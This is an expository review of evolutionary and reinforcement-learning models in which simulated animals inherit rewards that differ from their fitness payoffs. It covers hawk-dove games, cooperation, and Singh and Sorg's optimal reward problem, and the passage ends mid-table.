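In a very large population, hawks and doves have the same average payoff when half the animals play hawk. In a small group with the same mixture, hawks do better because no animal plays against itself. In a group of ten with five hawks, each hawk can meet four other hawks and five doves, and averages 0.67 per contest. Each dove can meet five hawks and four other doves, and averages 0.44. Yet a dove that switched would be a sixth hawk and average only 0.33. Hawks would not gain by switching either, so every animal is making its best choice given what the others do.

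The animals in the simulation reach this point by learning. Each keeps an estimate R for each action:

R = (r₀ + total reward from the action so far) / (1 + number of times taken)

The animal's estimate for each action is close to that action's average reward. The positive constant r₀ encourages the animal to try both actions early on. After that, it mostly takes the action with the higher estimate and occasionally samples the other. The rule has no term for future reward, and the animals do not recognise one another. Each one learns only how well fighting and yielding work in its own group.

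When rewards equalled payoffs, hawk made up close to half of all choices in almost every group of ten. Most animals settled into one role, and those that mostly played hawk earned more. All the animals had the same learning rule and rewards, so the ones that got the better role did so by chance.

### Why overvaluing the prize pays

McNamara and colleagues then let the reward differ from the payoff. An inherited inflation factor α multiplies the value of the food but leaves the cost of injury unchanged, so an item worth 2 brings a reward of 2α and a lost fight still brings −4. If a share h of an animal's opponents play hawk, the payoffs imply that hawk is the more rewarding action when

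h < αV/C

An unbiased animal therefore prefers hawk as long as fewer than half of its opponents play it. At α = 1.2 the limit rises to 60 per cent, and at α = 2 or more the animal never learns to prefer dove. The override threshold here depends on what the rest of the group is doing, whereas for the bird choosing between bark and soil it was a fixed number.

Suppose the group of ten has settled with five hawks, and a mutant that values food highly enough to keep fighting replaces one of the doves. There are now six hawks, each averaging 0.33. Any one of them would get 0.44 by yielding. The mutant's inflated reward keeps it fighting, but the other hawks' rewards are accurate, so one of them eventually learns to yield. That leaves five hawks, including the mutant, each averaging 0.67. Compared with yielding, the mutant loses 0.11 per contest while the others are learning and gains 0.22 per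 contest afterwards, so it comes out ahead if the others take less than two-thirds of their time together to adjust.

The simulations are consistent with this reasoning. A single animal with a factor above one had a higher payoff rate than the unbiased learners that made up the rest of the population.

McNamara and colleagues compare this animal to the first mover in a Stackelberg game, who commits to an action before the second player replies. The first mover may do best with an action that would be a poor choice if the second player's action were fixed, because it leads to a favourable reply. The biased animal has a similar advantage because the others adjust fully to its behaviour, while it does not adjust fully to theirs. In these groups an inflated reward was enough to avoid exploitation, although some theorists have argued that a player in a repeated game must be able to represent what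 others believe to do so.

### When everyone has the bias

To see how far the bias would evolve, McNamara and colleagues divided a population of 15,000 into groups in each generation. Animals reproduced in proportion to their payoff rate plus a background amount. Each offspring inherited the average of its two parents' inflation factors, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 10,000 generations, the average factor in the hawk–dove game rose quickly and then levelled off.

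It settled well above one in small groups, lower in larger groups, and close to one in groups of 50. Larger groups weaken the incentive in two ways. The advantage of being a hawk in an evenly split group of G animals is 2/(G − 1), which is 0.22 in a group of ten but only 0.04 in a group of 50. A stubborn hawk also makes up much less of the others' experience, because each of them meets it in one contest out of 49 instead of one in nine.

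Nobody gains from overvaluing food once the whole population does it. By the inequality above, a factor between 1.11 and 1.33 shared by a group of ten would lead to six hawks instead of five. Hawks and doves would then both average 0.33, whereas the average with five hawks was 0.56. In the simulated populations too, the hawks' advantage disappeared, mean fitness fell, and most animals earned slightly more per contest as doves than as hawks. An animal that yielded more often would still not benefit, because its neighbours would learn to fight more.

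Selection can therefore maintain a bias that leaves the population worse off than if nobody had it. Unlike a resolute punisher, whose behaviour is rigid, these animals still respond to the mixture of hawks and doves around them, and the bias only shifts the point at which they give way. The social explanation therefore applies to inaccurate rewards in a wider range of games than it does to behaviour that learning cannot change.

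Two other games gave similar results. In one, animals could forage alone or share a common food source. In the other, the producer–scrounger game, they could search for food or take a share of what others found. In both games, the animals typically evolved to overvalue food from the more selfish option. The exceptions were producer–scrounger groups of three or four, which have no stable division of roles. In those groups, the factor evolved to less than 0.75, so the animals undervalued scrounged food.

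### Consistency and early habits

A bias can benefit a player even when neither action is the selfish one. McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, give an example with five players and two actions, A and B. A player's payoff in each round is the number of others who chose the opposite action. If all five choose at random, each averages 2. If one player always chooses B while the other four learn, the learners end up choosing B a third of the time, because at that frequency both actions give them an average of 2. Since each learner then chooses A two-thirds of the time, the player that always chooses B averages 8/3, or about 2.67. Always choosing A would work equally well.

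The same study tested an inherited initial preference for one action, which is similar to a starting-value bias. Such a bias would soon fade in a victim of theft, but it can last in the producer–scrounger game. An animal that begins by scrounging drives the others towards searching. This makes scrounging more profitable, which reinforces the animal's early habit. It may then scrounge for the rest of its life even though its rewards are accurate.

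In groups of ten, the population converged on a bias that made scrounged food about 11 per cent more rewarding than the same food found by searching, which was enough to balance the selection pressures. This balance was fragile because individuals that differed from the average in either direction did slightly better than those at it. When the simulated animals reproduced asexually, the population split into three types. Some overvalued scrounged food, some overvalued food they had found themselves, and some were nearly unbiased and became searchers or scroungers depending on their group and on luck. When the initial leaning evolved instead of the reward, there were two types, committed scroungers and flexible learners.

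This split in the population could explain why animals of one species differ in how much they adjust to experience. But under the model of sexual reproduction, which blends the parents' traits, the population stayed clustered around a single value. In the hawk–dove game, selection for splitting was very weak.

### Rewards for cooperating

The biases described so far have mostly led animals to take more for themselves. In *Learning to Cooperate*, Dridi and Akçay (2018) asked whether learners could also evolve to find cooperation rewarding. Their simulated animals play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by a larger amount, b, while defecting changes neither payoff. Each animal inherits four rewards, one for each combination of its own action and its partner's. These rewards can be any positive or negative numbers,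 regardless of the payoffs.

After each round, the animal adds the reward, weighted by a shrinking learning rate, to its score for the action it just took. It chooses the action with the higher score more often. Since the scores accumulate, the animal becomes steadily more likely to choose an action that keeps bringing a positive reward, and less likely to choose one that keeps bringing a negative reward. Dridi and Akçay show that a pair can settle on a single outcome only if both members find that outcome rewarding.

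Their mathematical analysis compares four types of reward:

| Type | Both cooperate | Only it cooperates | Only its partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Positive | Negative | Positive | Zero |
| Other-regarding | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Selfish | Negative | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| Manipulator | Positive | Negative | Positive | Negative |

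The realistic type's rewards have the same signs as its payoffs. Two realistic animals may learn to cooperate or to defect, depending on how their early rounds go. A realistic animal paired with a selfish one learns to defect, so the selfish one cannot exploit it for long.

Selfish rewards are never fully stable in this analysis. Two selfish animals always defect and earn nothing. A mutant with realistic rewards also earns nothing from selfish partners, but it may cooperate with another realistic animal. That advantage is tiny while the mutants are rare, because they hardly ever meet each other.

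Other-regarding animals lose when they compete directly with any other type. They can survive alongside realistic animals only if realistic animals cooperate with them more often than with each other. If b = 3, c = 1 and realistic pairs reach mutual cooperation half the time, an other-regarding mutant must reach it with realistic partners more than two-thirds of the time to spread.

Dridi and Akçay then ran simulations in which all four rewards could evolve freely. When b was small relative to c, the most common type had a positive reward for every outcome except being the only one to cooperate, and it behaved much like the realistic type. As b increased, this type declined, and other types that liked mutual cooperation and disliked being exploited became more common. Selfish rewards accounted for roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the simulated time whatever the ratio of b to c. Conditional cooperators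 succeed by gaining from one another and limiting their losses to defectors. Selfish animals are never exploited, and few of the other common types could displace them.

The results were essentially the same whether pairs stayed together for 50 rounds or 150. When pairs had only ten rounds, selfish rewards were the most common type at every ratio of b to c, because conditional cooperators did not have enough time to learn to defect against selfish partners.

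The evolved rewards differed from the payoffs. On average, mutual defection had the highest reward, although its payoff is only the third highest of the four. This high reward helps an animal settle quickly into defecting when its partner will not cooperate.

In a further set of simulations, rewards depended directly on both players' payoffs, and concern for the partner evolved when b was large enough. Mutual defection then became rarer, but mutual cooperation did not become more common. Instead, more pairs ended up with one animal cooperating and the other defecting.

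### Can selfish learners hold their ground?

McAvoy and colleagues approach the same problem by comparing two complete learning rules. A learner's strategy is its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. The learner repeatedly considers a slightly different strategy and adopts it if doing so serves its aim. A selfish learner tries to raise its own payoff. The other kind of learner tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two players are doing about equally well, and to reduce the gap between them when they are not.

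In a prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6 per cent of runs. When one of them used the rival rule instead, most pairs cooperated. The rival occasionally cooperates even when both players have been defecting, which gives it some influence over its partner. It can reach a strategy that makes its cooperation depend on its partner's, so that cooperating is the partner's most profitable reply. The selfish learner then learns to cooperate.

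The rule needs to include both total payoff and equality. A learner rewarded only for the total payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected, and one rewarded only for equality tended to get equal but low payoffs.

The rival rule also needs enough learning steps to succeed. With fewer than about 20, selfish learning came out ahead. After about 60, the rival rule could spread from a small initial share of the population and replace selfish learning. Selfish learning could still survive in the hero game, where the players do best when they choose different actions but disagree about who should do which, and in one version of the snowdrift game, whose payoffs have the same order as those of hawk–dove. Selfish learners already tend to reach the highest total payoff in these games, though they may divide it unfairly, so the rival rule has little to improve.

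However, McAvoy and colleagues designed the rival rule themselves and tested it mainly against selfish learning. Their results show that selfish learning can lose, but not which rule would evolve in its place.

They also reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against a computer. In the two treatments they compared most closely, participants would have earned the most by cooperating in every round. Full cooperation gave equal payoffs with a generous program and very unequal ones with an extortionate program. Cooperation began at 31 per cent and rose to 85 per cent against the generous program, but ended at only 33 per cent against the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when the experimenters told participants in advance that they were playing a computer. People apparently gave up money to avoid rewarding a greedy partner, but only when they thought the partner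 was human. As with punishment, they could have inherited this reluctance or learned it.

### When nobody can see the bias

Economists have studied similar questions using the indirect evolutionary approach, which McNamara and colleagues trace to Werner Güth. In these models, players act on inherited preferences but reproduce according to their payoffs, so preferences play the role that rewards play for reinforcement learners.

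The main objection to the social explanation also comes from this literature. Selection may favour a concern for others if players can observe one another's preferences before they act, but otherwise it leads back to preferences that match fitness. Dridi and Akçay attribute this objection to Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and to Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007).

Suppose an animal that overvalues food meets a stranger once in the hawk–dove game. The stranger has learned how common hawks are in the population but knows nothing about this animal, so the bias cannot make the stranger more likely to yield. The bias can only make the animal fight when yielding would have been better, so selection should remove it. Very large groups have a similar effect, because one animal's behaviour hardly changes what the others experience.

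The hawk–dove simulations suggest that a bias can evolve even when partners cannot infer each other's preferences from behaviour over repeated meetings, as the usual reply assumes they can. The simulated animals could not tell one another apart or work out what another animal wanted, and a bias still evolved. It was enough that the biased animal's behaviour noticeably affected each animal's experience of fighting, and that the group stayed together long enough for the bias's benefits to outweigh its losses.

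Still, in repeated play, the other players can learn about a player's reward only from its behaviour. As in the theft game, a player that foresaw their reactions could be just as stubborn without the bias. It could also stop being stubborn in the last few rounds, when it no longer had a reason to teach them.

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, build their model on the favourable side of this divide. Each player inherits a weight δ between 0 and 1, which sets how much it values the other player's payoff relative to its own:

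subjective payoff = (1 − δ) × own payoff + δ × other's payoff

Players know each other's weights and meet for a single game. They play an equilibrium of the game defined by their subjective payoffs, but their reproduction depends on the objective payoffs.

An example prisoner's dilemma shows how the weight δ affects behaviour. Mutual cooperation gives each player 4.5, mutual defection gives each player 1, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Against a cooperator, a player values cooperating at 4.5 and defecting at 5(1 − δ), so it prefers to cooperate if δ is above 0.1. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 5δ and defecting at 1, so it prefers to defect if δ is below 0.2. A player with a weight between 0.1 and 0.2 is therefore a conditional cooperator. Below 0.1 it always defects, and above 0.2 it always cooperates.

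A player that visibly gives a little weight to others' payoffs can now benefit from doing so. A conditional cooperator will not cooperate with a player it knows to be selfish, but it may cooperate with one whose weight on others' payoffs is high enough. In the simulations, populations of purely selfish players did not remain selfish. With the payoff for defecting alone set at 5, cooperation evolved when the payoff for mutual cooperation was above 4.

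The model shows how much a visible preference can affect play in a single meeting, without a series of losses to teach the partner. Salahshour and Couzin call the assumption that players recognise one another's altruism crucial, and suggest that reputation or physical cues might make it realistic. Their players work out equilibria from known preferences rather than learning by trial and error, so we cannot infer from the model whether a Q-learner with the same weight would learn to behave the same way.

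### Whose success selects the reward

Another difficulty with a bias towards helping is that partners who learn may exploit it. Wang, Hughes and colleagues examined this in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), using neural-network agents in two five-player video games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly where players have picked too many, and not at all once an area is bare.

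Each agent's total reward was the apples it collected, minus any penalties, plus an amount that a small neural network calculated from all the players' recent or expected rewards. This network evolved over many episodes while the agents learned to play. Without it, groups eventually scored about zero in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, the score they would get by picking apples as fast as possible.

When agents met at random, giving each one its own reward network, selected by that agent's success, did not improve results in Cleanup and improved them only moderately in Harvest. Wang and colleagues conclude that these networks tended to evolve selfishly. In Cleanup, an agent that liked others to have apples would spend time cleaning, and the more it cleaned, the more the others would gain by staying in the orchard. Its partners would therefore learn to leave the cleaning to it, whereas partners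 in a hawk–dove contest learn to yield to the biased animal.

Two changes together solved the problem. The first grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so that cooperative agents played with one another. The second gave the agents reward networks. Without these networks, grouping did not change the scores.

The other change was to give all five players in an episode the same reward network and to select that network by the group's total score. The agents' policies, which determine their actions, still competed on individual success. Groups with a shared network did about as well as the sorted groups, even though their members met at random. They also matched agents that researchers in an earlier study had designed by hand to dislike inequality.

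Because players in a group share the reward network, none of them can bring in a more selfish reward. A mutant with such a reward would spread under individual selection, and animals that each inherit their own reward have no protection against it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared reward could represent a cultural norm among humans. Their results do not carry over directly to animals that have to learn from scratch, because they gave their agents accurate information about one another's rewards and let new agents inherit learned policies as well as reward networks.

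### Rules that allow no excuses

In all these models, partners respond to what a player does or wants. People also respond to the reasons others give, which are sometimes false. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* that a rigid rule can be useful because under it people gain nothing by making false excuses.

In the model, people first decide whether to contribute to a shared project. Contributing is usually worthwhile for the group, but some people face a hardship, such as illness, that makes the harm of contributing outweigh the benefit. Observers then decide whom to trust in later dealings. They can see who contributed, but they sometimes mistake a selfish refusal for one caused by hardship. Under a flexible norm, observers continue to trust people who appear to have had a good reason not to contribute, whereas under a rigid norm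 they trust only those who contributed.

People in the model differ in their discount factor, or patience. Suppose contributing normally lowers a person's payoff by 0.5 and the next observer's trust is worth 2. Under the rigid norm, anyone with patience above 0.25 contributes in normal circumstances. Under the flexible norm, if observers accept 40 per cent of false excuses, only people with patience above about 0.42 do so. People with patience between these two values contribute only when excuses do not count.

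The rigid norm can also lead to wasteful contributions. Suppose that contributing under hardship lowers a person's own payoff by 2 and benefits the others by only 0.75. With Lie-Panis and colleagues' other parameter values, anyone with a patience above 0.67 still contributes, to avoid losing the observers' trust. The flexible norm avoids this waste, but it can break down when people are impatient or excuses are easy to fake. The rigid norm can sustain cooperation in some of those conditions. Lie-Panis and colleagues therefore expect flexible rules among family and friends and for hardships that others can easily check, and rigid rules among strangers.

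This is a different benefit of rigidity from the one in the theft game, where thieves have no chance to plead hunger. If they could, and a plausible excuse calmed the victim's anger, thieves would have a reason to invent excuses. An inherited liking for punishment that ignored excuses could remove that incentive, but victims would sometimes punish a thief who really was starving. Lie-Panis and colleagues do not model this. Their rigidity lies in the observers' rule for deciding whom to trust, and they look for equilibria among people who weigh what they give up against future benefits. In their model, no rewards evolve and nobody learns by trial and error. They leave the evolutionary dynamics to future work.

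## Biases that make up for a learner's limits

A forager that lives alone has no partner to deter or exploit, so the social explanation cannot account for a bias in its rewards. The bias may instead make up for the forager's limits. Animals have short lives, see only part of their surroundings and forget much of what they have seen. An agent with limits like these can earn a higher payoff if its reward differs from that payoff.

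### Which reward is best for a given learner

Singh and colleagues proposed a definition of the best reward in 2009. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, later wrote it as a formula, which in slightly different notation is:

r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} E_{M∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r), M⟩} [F(h)]

R is the set of reward functions that the learner A could have inherited, and A(r) is the learner equipped with one of them, r. P is the probability distribution over the environments in which such learners may find themselves, and M is one environment drawn from it. The expression ⟨A(r), M⟩ stands for the learner's lifetime in M. Because of chance, the same learner in the same environment can have many different histories, and h is one of them. F(h) is the fitness of a history, such as the number of meals in it. The two E's average fitness over histories and over environments,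 and arg max selects the reward function with the highest average, which is the optimal reward function, r*.

The set R always includes a reward equal to the payoff, so by definition the best member of the set does at least as well as that one. The definition does not establish whether any other reward does better, or how to find r*. Singh and colleagues tried thousands of candidates in simulation, whereas Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that improves the reward while the agent is running. Natural selection is also a search among reward functions, but it is not guaranteed to find the best one.

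### A dislike of thirst

In their first 2009 experiment, Singh and colleagues used a grid of 6 × 6 squares with internal walls. One corner held food and another held water, and these corners differed from one life to the next. The agent was a Q-learner that could move, eat and drink. A meal kept it fed for one step, and each fed step added one to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each agent lived for 75,000 steps.

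The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Of the 3,240 such rewards in the search, the best gave −0.05 for each step when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and 0.5 or more when it was fed. Thirst therefore added a penalty of 0.04 when the agent was hungry, although fitness did not depend on thirst. This penalty is small on any one step, but at a discount factor of 0.99, avoiding it on every future step is worth 0.04/(1 − 0.99), or 4.

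Every reward function that beat the best payoff-based one penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties around that value gave any advantage. Agents that found relief from thirst too rewarding spent more of their lives not thirsty but did not eat often enough. An agent rewarded only for food could in principle learn to value water, since water makes meals possible. The inherited penalty gave agents a reason to drink before they had learned that connection.

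### Playing with empty boxes

The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. When the agent opened a closed box, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat the food during that step or the food escaped. An open box closed with probability 0.1 per step. In one version, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so nothing it did in that time could add to its fitness.

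Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions and report their average results over 200 sampled environments. These are the best rewards for the version in which food came late:

| State of the agent and boxes | Best reward | Best payoff-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
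| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward made opening a box worth 0.04 more than doing nothing, even when the box was empty. During the half of its life without food, an agent with this reward learned where the boxes were and how to move between them. When food arrived, it ate at a nearly constant rate from the start, while the agent with the payoff-based reward still had to learn that boxes mattered. Even after learning this, the second agent mostly waited beside one box for it to close. This wasted time, because an open box takes ten steps to close on average and walking to the other box takes fewer.

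Rewarding open boxes more strongly was not always better. Some rewards in the search led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents did not stop to eat.

Both columns of the table give hungry steps a negative value. Adding a constant to every reward does not change which behaviour is best in the long run, but it can change how an agent learns. At −0.01 per step, a life without food is worth −0.01/(1 − 0.99), or −1. The agent's estimates began close to zero, so untried actions looked better than those that had led to negative rewards, and it explored widely. Payoff-based rewards that gave hungry steps exactly zero did much worse, presumably because they did not encourage this exploration.

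An inherited starting-value bias towards opening boxes would have been less useful here, because it would have faded long before any food appeared. Singh and colleagues make the same point about "shaping rewards", which are extra rewards that Andrew Ng and others designed to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Eric Wiewiora showed that adding a shaping reward is equivalent to changing the agent's starting estimates, so its influence also disappears with experience. A reward that permanently changes what a learner is trying to do can be more useful if the learner will never reach the best behaviour on its own.

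### When life is short

The best reward also depends on how much time the learner has. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, showed this with a Q-learner that could eat worms or use them as bait for fish. A worm was worth 0.04 and a fish 1.0. Eating worms was easy to learn, because the agent only had to find them and stay there. For each fish, it had to pick up a worm and carry it around several walls without eating it.

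Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The reward could depend only on what the agent had just eaten:

| Lifetime in steps | Best reward for a worm | Best reward for a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | None |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

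The agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, so the reward for fish hardly mattered in shorter lives. In lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but had too little time left to make up for the worms it missed while learning, and an aversion to fish kept it from trying. In longer lives fishing was worthwhile, and an aversion to worms stopped the agent from eating its bait.

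A rough calculation shows why the change comes where it does. A worm-eater earns 0.04 per step from early in life. A fisher that earns nothing for its first 12,000 steps must then average about 0.074 per step, or one fish every 13 or 14 steps, to match the worm-eater's total by step 26,000. With rewards that preserved the true values of worms and fish, fishing became better only when the agent lived for at least about 40,000 steps. More random exploration also delayed the change, because an agent carrying a worm was more likely to eat it by accident.

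An agent with the best reward for a life of 20,000 steps would keep avoiding a food worth 25 worms if it lived for 100,000 steps instead. An observer could easily take this rigid aversion for a defect, but selection among agents that lived for 20,000 steps would have favoured it over an accurate reward.

A learner's life can also be too short for learning because the mistake it would learn from is fatal. Sorg cites the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who observe that many people remain afraid of a snake after being told it is harmless. People sometimes misidentify snakes, and a person who tests their judgement on the wrong snake may not survive to learn from the mistake. It can therefore be safer if the fear does not depend on the person's own judgement.

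### When memory or perception is poor

Singh and colleagues also studied an agent limited by its memory. It lived for 10,000 steps on a 3 × 3 grid whose three rows were dead-end corridors. There was always one worm, at the end of one of the corridors, and the agent could see it only when it was on the same square. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Ideally, the agent would have remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal, but it planned using only what it could currently observe.

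The reward could combine two ingredients. One was 1 when the agent had just eaten and 0 otherwise. The other depended on c, the number of steps since the agent had last taken the same action in the same situation:

novelty = 1 − 1/c

An action's novelty is 0 if it is repeated immediately, 0.5 if repeated after two steps, and 0.9 after ten. The best reward gave food a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989. Repeating an action after two steps therefore earned a novelty reward of about 0.49, more than three times the reward for food.

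| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Food only | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moved at random | 60.5 |
| Food and novelty | 408.7 |

The agent did worse with an accurate reward than with no reward. It planned from a record of what had followed each action, so it expected food in places where it had found some before, and it got stuck. The novelty reward made staying put so unrewarding that the agent searched the corridors even though its expectations were still wrong.

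The novelty reward could not fully replace memory. In a longer version of the experiment, *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) compared the same forgetful agent with one that could remember which corridors it had checked. With the best reward, the forgetful agent ate about 65 per cent as often as the agent with a memory.

In another of their worlds, a dark room lay on the shortest route between two feeding places. The agent could not tell the room's two squares apart, so it kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other. It averaged 0.014 worms per step. The best reward penalised the agent for being in places where its predictions kept failing. This raised the average to 0.090, almost as high as for an agent that always took the long way round. Sorg likens this penalty to anxiety. The penalty also worked well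 in a second world, where the obstacle was a strong wind, because it responded to the agent's own errors and not to anything specific to the dark room.

The gains in these worlds are large partly because the researchers built each world to expose a particular limit. Sorg and colleagues also used a task they had not designed, in which a learner must swing up a jointed arm. Rewarding the height of the arm's tip helped at every setting except the crudest, where the learner represented the arm's position too coarsely to use the extra information. The experiments show that an inaccurate reward can be better for a limited learner, but not how often this happens in nature.

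### What an unlimited learner would gain

Sorg and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan, using the same corridors but letting it see the worm from anywhere. In the worst position, the agent had to plan eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. With no planning, it moved at random whatever its reward was. With eight steps or more, rewarding only food already produced the best behaviour. In between, adding a reward for novelty helped, in some cases by at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

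The 2010 paper conjectured that an agent with no limits gains nothing from a reward other than the payoff. Its wording compares a limited agent with an unlimited one, but its reasoning compares two unlimited agents, one rewarded by the payoff and the other by the best available reward. Sorg restates the conjecture as a comparison of two unlimited agents and derives it from the definition of an unlimited agent.

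The derivation treats an agent as a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history. At least one such rule gives the highest expected payoff in the environment. An unlimited agent rewarded by its payoff follows one of these best rules, so changing its reward cannot raise its expected payoff.

The derivation is short because "unlimited" is such a strong assumption. An unlimited agent makes the best possible use of its observations from its first step, which includes exploring exactly as much as is worthwhile. No animal comes close, so the claim is most useful when applied to limits that matter in a particular environment. For example, a planner that looks eight steps ahead has limits, but none that matter in a world of nine squares. By the same standard, discounting is a limit whenever late payoffs contribute fully to fitness but the learner gives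 them less weight.

Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about human preferences. In their analysis, someone who fully understood the causes and statistics of the world would do best by caring only about how many descendants they have. Someone without that understanding gains an evolutionary advantage by also caring about intermediate things such as food and sex.

### Is an adapting partner just another limit?

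The biases of punishers and competitors seem to contradict this claim, because these biases helped only when other agents adapted to them. Whether they do depends on what those agents adapt to.

The claim still holds if partners respond only to behaviour. In that case, what a thief has learned so far is a hidden part of the victim's environment, as the worm's location was for the forager. A far-sighted victim that understood thieves would not need to like punishing them, so on this view the liking makes up for a limit, as the forager's liking for novelty did.

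The claim fails if partners respond to the reward itself. In Sorg's framework, what happens next depends only on the history and the agent's action, so a reward can affect the world only through what the agent does. This assumption does not hold for Frank's visibly angry person or for the players in Salahshour and Couzin's model, who know one another's preferences. A player known to be selfish cannot get a conditional cooperator to cooperate, however well it reasons, because the partner responds to the player's lack of concern for others rather than to its actions.

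The formula for r* also treats the distribution of environments, P, as fixed, but each animal's environment includes other animals whose inherited rewards are evolving too. The optimal reward function is therefore only the best reply to the current population. Successive best replies can leave everyone worse off, as happened in the hawk–dove game when the tendency to overvalue food spread through the population.

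### Investors who overestimate their costs

Leimar and McNamara, in *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias*, examine a game in which the social explanation and the limited-learner explanation meet. Animals live in fixed groups and repeatedly choose how much to invest in a joint project. Everyone benefits equally from the group's average investment, ā, but each animal bears the cost of its own investment, a. Animals also differ in quality, q, and investing costs less for those of higher quality. With the values used in the simulations, the payoff from one round is:

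payoff = (1 + 4ā − ā²) − (a + a²/2 − qa)

Each animal has an average investment θ, and its actual investments vary randomly around it with a standard deviation σ of 0.05. It also keeps an estimate w of how much reward a round usually brings. After receiving a reward R, it updates both:

δ = R − w

new w = w + 0.04 · δ

new θ = θ + 0.002 · δ · (a − θ)/σ²

When an animal invests more than usual and the reward is better than expected, δ and a − θ are both positive, so its average investment rises. If the reward is instead worse than expected, the average falls. The rule contains no term for later rounds, so the animal learns how its investment affects the current reward but not how it affects its partners' later behaviour.

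That omission matters because when one animal invests less, an extra unit of investment becomes more valuable to the group, and its partners learn to make up part of the shortfall. An animal that learns only from immediate rewards never takes advantage of this.

Leimar and McNamara then let selection act on a bias d in how animals perceive their own quality. An animal of quality q learns as if its quality were q + d, but its fitness still depends on q. When d is negative, investing seems less worthwhile to the animal than it is. At d = −0.5, each unit of investment brings 0.5 less in reward than in payoff.

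The next table applies the model's equations to two animals, both with a quality of 0.5. It shows where each animal's learning settles, with the first animal's figure listed first.

| Which animals have a bias of −0.5 | Investments | Payoffs per round |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 and 0.75 | 2.78 and 2.78 |
| Only the first | 0.38 and 0.88 | 2.85 and 2.29 |
| Both | 0.50 and 0.50 | 2.38 and 2.38 |

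The biased animal gains 0.07 per round by investing less, because its partner invests more. If the partner had kept investing 0.75, the biased animal would have settled at 0.42 and earned 2.70, less than it would have earned without the bias. Once both animals have the bias, each earns less than if neither had it. But neither would gain by losing the bias alone, because an unbiased animal with a biased partner earns only 2.29.

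In simulated populations of pairs with qualities between 0 and 1, the average bias evolved to −0.49, close to the −0.50 that the mathematical analysis predicted. This bias makes animals contribute less to others, whereas the bias in the hawk–dove game makes them try to take more. Neither bias stops them from adjusting to their group.

A learner with foresight would not need this bias. By the same equations, an animal that knew how an unbiased partner would react, and whose rewards equalled its payoffs, would invest 0.41 and earn 2.85. A short-sighted learner with a bias of −0.45 settles at exactly the same investment. Here the bias compensates for the learner's lack of foresight, which supports the view that the learner fails to model its partner's reactions.

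The equivalence holds only if the partner learns and will adjust. If both animals had foresight, each would want the other to make up the shortfall, and neither could rely on the other to do so.

Leimar and McNamara also found that the bias depended on group size. It was largest in pairs, close to zero in large groups, and zero on average in animals that invested alone. The solitary animals used the same short-sighted learning rule, but they had no partners whose later reactions they could fail to take into account. So in this model, the bias requires both the learner's limits and the presence of partners.

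An inherited bias is also a cruder solution than foresight. The model's equations give an ideal bias of −0.6 for the lowest-quality pairs and −0.4 for the highest-quality pairs. An animal inherits one bias before it knows what kind of partner it will have, so the bias is too weak in some pairs and too strong in others.

Real animals might overcome the limit by learning how partners respond, but Leimar and McNamara think this would be difficult. An animal would have to try different levels of investment in several groups and connect each level with rewards many rounds later. Ivan Pavlov found that animals usually associate two events only when the second follows soon after the first. The best-known exception is taste aversion, in which an animal learns to avoid a food that made it ill some time after it ate. An animal that was similarly good at connecting its own behaviour with a partner's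 later response would need a smaller bias, or none.

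## Biases that store what stays true across generations

An inherited bias that stores information about a stable environment can be useful even without partners who adapt. Rigid behaviour should then evolve where the best action rarely changes and learning is slow, risky or misleading, and flexible behaviour where an animal's own experience is a better guide than its ancestry.

### Change within and between generations

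According to an older argument based only on how much the environment changes, learning should evolve somewhere between no change and completely erratic change. A fixed response is best in a world that never changes, as long as learning carries some fitness penalty. There is nothing to learn if the world is so erratic that the past holds no information about the future.

In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens distinguished two time scales that this argument had treated as one. Conditions can change between generations, which makes the parents' circumstances a poor guide to their offspring's, or within a lifetime, which makes an animal's early experience a poor guide to its later life.

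| | Parents' conditions are a good guide | Parents' conditions are a poor guide |
|---|---|---|
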